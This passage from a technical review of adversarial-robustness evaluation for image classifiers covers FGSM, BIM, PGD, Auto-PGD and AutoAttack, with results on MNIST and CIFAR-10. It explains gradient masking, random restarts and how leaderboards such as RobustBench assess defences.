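$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right),$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$. If the gradient has not changed, $v$ is 1 and the method uses the largest step allowed. If the gradient has changed direction, $v$ is lower and the step is shorter. With the paper's settings for a budget of 8, the maximum step is 16, and the formula gives 10.2 for $v$ = 0.5 and 5.1 for $v$ = 0. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. Training already computes almost everything that the formula needs, and the method uses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches, so it requires no extra attack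 steps.

On PathMNIST, the full method was 45.6% accurate under ten steps of PGD. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel made almost no difference (45.4%), but removing the adjustment to curvature reduced accuracy to 17.2%. The paper presents variety in the perturbations as an important part of the method, yet in this experiment nearly all the measured benefit came from the adjustment to curvature. The random start remained in place throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety it adds matters.

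On CIFAR-10, the formula chose the maximum step almost throughout training, so adjustment to curvature can't explain much of the method's success there. Because the method clips only to the pixel range, a uniform start within the budget followed by steps between 0 and 16 gives perturbations about 1.29 times as long as FGSM's, if the noise and the gradient signs are independent. Like N-FGSM, the method avoided the collapse with longer perturbations than those that make plain FGSM training fail.

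Timing is the best evidence that curvature comes before the collapse and is not just a result of it. In one CIFAR-10 run in *SORA*, the similarity between the gradients before and after the attack step began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated. Pan saw a longer interval in three runs, where the similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped.

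## Which of these attacks should be used to test a model today?

FGSM, BIM and R+FGSM can each show that a model is vulnerable, but none is strong enough to show how robust it is. Accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss harmful perturbations. Mądry and colleagues lowered this bound for their robust MNIST network by computing more gradients for each image.

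| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

FGSM produced less than half the error rate of the strongest attack (4.4% against 10.7%). Croce and Hein later reduced the released network's accuracy to 88.5%, and its true robust accuracy may be lower.

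Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For an MNIST model trained to make such proofs possible, Croce and Hein report a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under attack, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Such a narrow range is unusual. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, lists only upper bounds because proven lower bounds are often far too low.

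### Quick checks with one gradient

If one gradient step fools a model on most images, the model is clearly not robust, and FGSM or R+FGSM can show this with very little computation. But passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness. Wang and Zhang's FGSM-trained model had an error rate of 0.9% under FGSM and 100% under BIM, and Tramèr and colleagues' network trained on R+FGSM resisted that attack but not PGD.

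*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used checklist, advises researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack. It also warns against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. It describes BIM and PGD as nearly identical apart from the random start, so running both adds little, and a second attack of a different kind is more useful.

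### What an unexpected ranking suggests

Weak attacks are more useful for comparison. An attack with more steps, more information or a larger budget should succeed more often than a weaker one. If it doesn't, there is usually a problem with the attack or the model's gradients.

| Result | What it suggests | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a multi-step one | The multi-step attack has a bug or a bad step size, or the gradients are masked | Plot the loss at each step and try smaller steps |
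| A transfer or gradient-free attack beats a white-box one | The gradients are masked | Examine the images that only the first attack fools |
| A random start raises the error rate greatly | The gradient at the original image is misleading | Take many steps from many random starts |
| The error rate does not rise with the budget | The attack is flawed | Increase the budget until accuracy falls to chance |
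| Doubling the number of steps still raises the error rate | The attack has not converged | Keep adding steps |

The budget comparison works because every perturbation allowed at a budget of 8 is also allowed at 16, so an ideal attack can't do worse at the larger budget. FGSM can do worse because it always takes the full step. Step-LL did slightly worse at 16 than at 8 even on an undefended Inception v3. The same result from a well-tuned PGD attack would be much more suspicious.

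At a budget of 127.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper on adversarial training reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at an even larger budget, 178.5. That accuracy reflects FGSM's weakness, since turning every image grey would have reduced it to chance.

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack may show only that the white-box attack is weak. Against the Inception v3 trained on Step-LL, the best transfer attack beat white-box Step-LL, but Iter-LL, using that same model's gradients, did far better than either. Masking can also be present when a random start makes little difference, as it was in Boytsov and colleagues' model with a front network.

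Measuring gradients cannot replace counting how often an attack succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared small networks trained with PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Networks with quite different accuracies under attack had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of attack steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better.

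### Checking the attack itself

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences with attacks designed for each one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites these defences as cases where researchers still overestimated robustness after the checklist appeared.

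Pintor and colleagues therefore built six automatic checks. Before the attack, their software looks for zero or missing gradients and for a loss that jumps around between nearby points. Afterwards, it looks for four further problems:

- The attack passed through a successful image but returned a different, unsuccessful one.
- The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
- The attack fooled a simplified stand-in for the model but not the model itself.
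- The attack failed even with no limit on the perturbation.

The first was a common programming fault. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image of a run, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. BIM probably had the same fault wherever it shared that code. FGSM produces only one image, so the fault could make a multi-step attack look weaker than FGSM even on a model with good gradients.

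Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*. They capped the number of forward and backward passes and always kept the best image found. They found five programming errors and inconsistent results between implementations of the same attack. Writing only "we used PGD" in a paper therefore leaves out information that can change the result.

### Random restarts

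With several random starts, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every run. Let $c_{i,r}$ be 1 if the model is right on image $i$ after the run from start $r$, and 0 if it is wrong. For $n$ images, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_r c_{i,r}.$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining different attacks in the same way. If one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 45, the stronger attack alone leaves the model 70% accurate, but the two together leave it 55% accurate. Averaging their results would give 72.5%, which overstates the model's accuracy under attack, since the stronger attack alone already lowers it to 70%.

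The number of starts needed depends on how rare successful starts are. If one start in 1,000 succeeds on a particular image, 20 starts have a 2% chance of finding a harmful perturbation, and 1,000 starts have a 63% chance. Carlini and colleagues say that at least 10 starts have been effective in earlier work.

In Mądry and colleagues' study, PGD reached similar losses from 100,000 random starts, with no extreme outliers, on five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. This seems to suggest that restarts hardly matter. Even if only 3 in 100,000 starts led to a much higher peak, this many runs would have had a 95% chance of finding one.

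Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks in the loss could still exist. A more practical limitation is that a small difference in loss can determine whether the model classifies an input correctly. If only two classes are plausible, a loss of 0.65 gives the true class a probability of 52%, so the model is right, while a loss of 0.75 gives it 47%, so the model is wrong. Restarts can therefore change the error rate without finding a much higher loss. On their MNIST network, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

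*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) gives a clearer example. They adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8, it was 57.4% accurate under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100 steps, so the attack appeared to have converged. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts on 1,000 of the test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

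The choice of those 1,000 images could account for up to about 3 points of the drop, so its exact size is uncertain. But the example shows why the doubling test isn't enough. The test can show that one run has stopped improving, but not what a different start would find.

Random step sizes explore with less computation than restarts. *WITCHcraft* draws each step size between zero and twice the usual one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 47.04% accuracy against 20 steps of ordinary PGD and 45.92% against 20 steps of random size. Ten restarts of ordinary PGD lowered accuracy to 45.21% but took up to ten times the computation. The advantage of random step sizes shrank to 0.09 percentage points with 100 steps on that model, but on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network it was 0.84 points with 100 steps and 0.91 with 500.

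### Auto-PGD chooses the step size

BIM and standard PGD keep the same step size throughout, whether or not the loss is improving. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations. With $\alpha_k$ as the current step size and Clip enforcing both the budget and the pixel range, one update is

$$z_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_k + \alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\},$$

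$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\}.$$

The first line is an ordinary BIM step. The second line goes three quarters of the way to the point that step reaches and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The first update has no previous move, so it is a plain BIM step.

The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 iterations, the method considers halving it at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if either condition holds:

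- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found so far. The checkpoints get closer together, so the run begins with a long search across the allowed region and ends with finer adjustments.

For example, on the made-up loss $L(u,v)=2u+v-3uv$ with a budget of 1 and a fixed step of 2, BIM moves to (1, 1), then to (−1, −1), and alternates between them forever. Auto-PGD starts with the same step size but reaches the best corner in five updates.

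| Update | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.94 |
| 3 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.70 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 3 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 4 |

Here momentum alone breaks the cycle. Without momentum, the halving rule would still break it. The step would fall to 1 at iteration 22 and to 0.5 at iteration 41, and the attack would reach the same corner after four more steps.

The gain on real models is modest. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models, using cross-entropy loss, and Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32. Average accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best. Most of the models where Auto-PGD lost had masked gradients, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on them.

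### Changing the loss and combining attacks

Switching to a different loss made a bigger difference. Cross-entropy gradients vanish when a model is extremely confident, as they did on the ballot classifiers. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), uses the raw class scores $z$, known as logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

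The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change this loss, but it makes the computer round the true class's probability to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient to zero. With DLR, the models' average accuracy under Auto-PGD fell from 54.0% to 48.5%.

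AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. The first two both use Auto-PGD. One runs once with cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a targeted version of the DLR loss against each of nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, also for nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

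Croce and Hein's results include the models of Mądry and of Hendrycks, and two defences from 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues. The table gives accuracies.

| Model | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 57.2% | 54.9% | 55.3% | 62.0% | 54.9% |
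| Mądry, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

No single attack is reliable on all four models. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD barely affected Pang's model, which other attacks defeated completely. On Hendrycks's model, it did no better than ordinary PGD with 100 steps, so the improvement there came from the targeted attacks, not the step rule. Similarly, in the earlier ImageNet result, Iter-LL fooled models on images where BIM failed.

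Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

### What leaderboards and papers now expect

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, with a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. It excludes three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those with mostly zero gradients, those that make random changes when classifying, and those that run an optimisation for each image. New entries must have a public paper and shared model weights.

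AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Xiao's model prompted this warning. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

The package page for Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench* sets the same three exclusions. The newest models it lists are from 2024, and the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack is 73.71%. The page also gives a 50-image example of how the choice of attack affects measured accuracy. A model is 58% accurate under a basic PGD attack and 52% accurate under two runs of Auto-PGD, a difference of three images.

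Recent papers mostly rely on AutoAttack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it and presents FGSM and PGD as early methods. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites Carlini and colleagues' checklist and runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool. FGSM is still used in teaching. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, is a deliberately simple demonstration for students that uses both FGSM and PGD.

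Researchers can, however, end up designing defences that happen to defeat a fixed suite such as AutoAttack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, an overview of evaluation methods, cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also describes defences that clean images with a diffusion model, whose apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly. Similarly, the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence did well under AutoAttack but not under an attack tailored to it. For an unusual defence, AutoAttack is therefore a minimum, and the evaluator also needs an adaptive attack, designed around how that defence works.

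BIM matters today mostly as a basis for later attacks. Auto-PGD keeps BIM's sign steps and clipping, and an evaluator who starts a PGD run at the original image is in effect running BIM. Such a run is worth including because a single randomly started PGD run was slightly weaker than BIM in Wang and Zhang's tests.

R+FGSM is not part of AutoAttack, and there is little reason to add it to a final evaluation. It has the advantage of needing only one gradient, but Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers would have the compute for 100 steps and not for 1,000. It remains useful alongside FGSM as a quick warning during development. If the random step greatly raises the error rate, the gradient at the original image is probably misleading. Even then, a short PGD run on one batch of images is a safer check, because a model can learn to resist R+FGSM as well.
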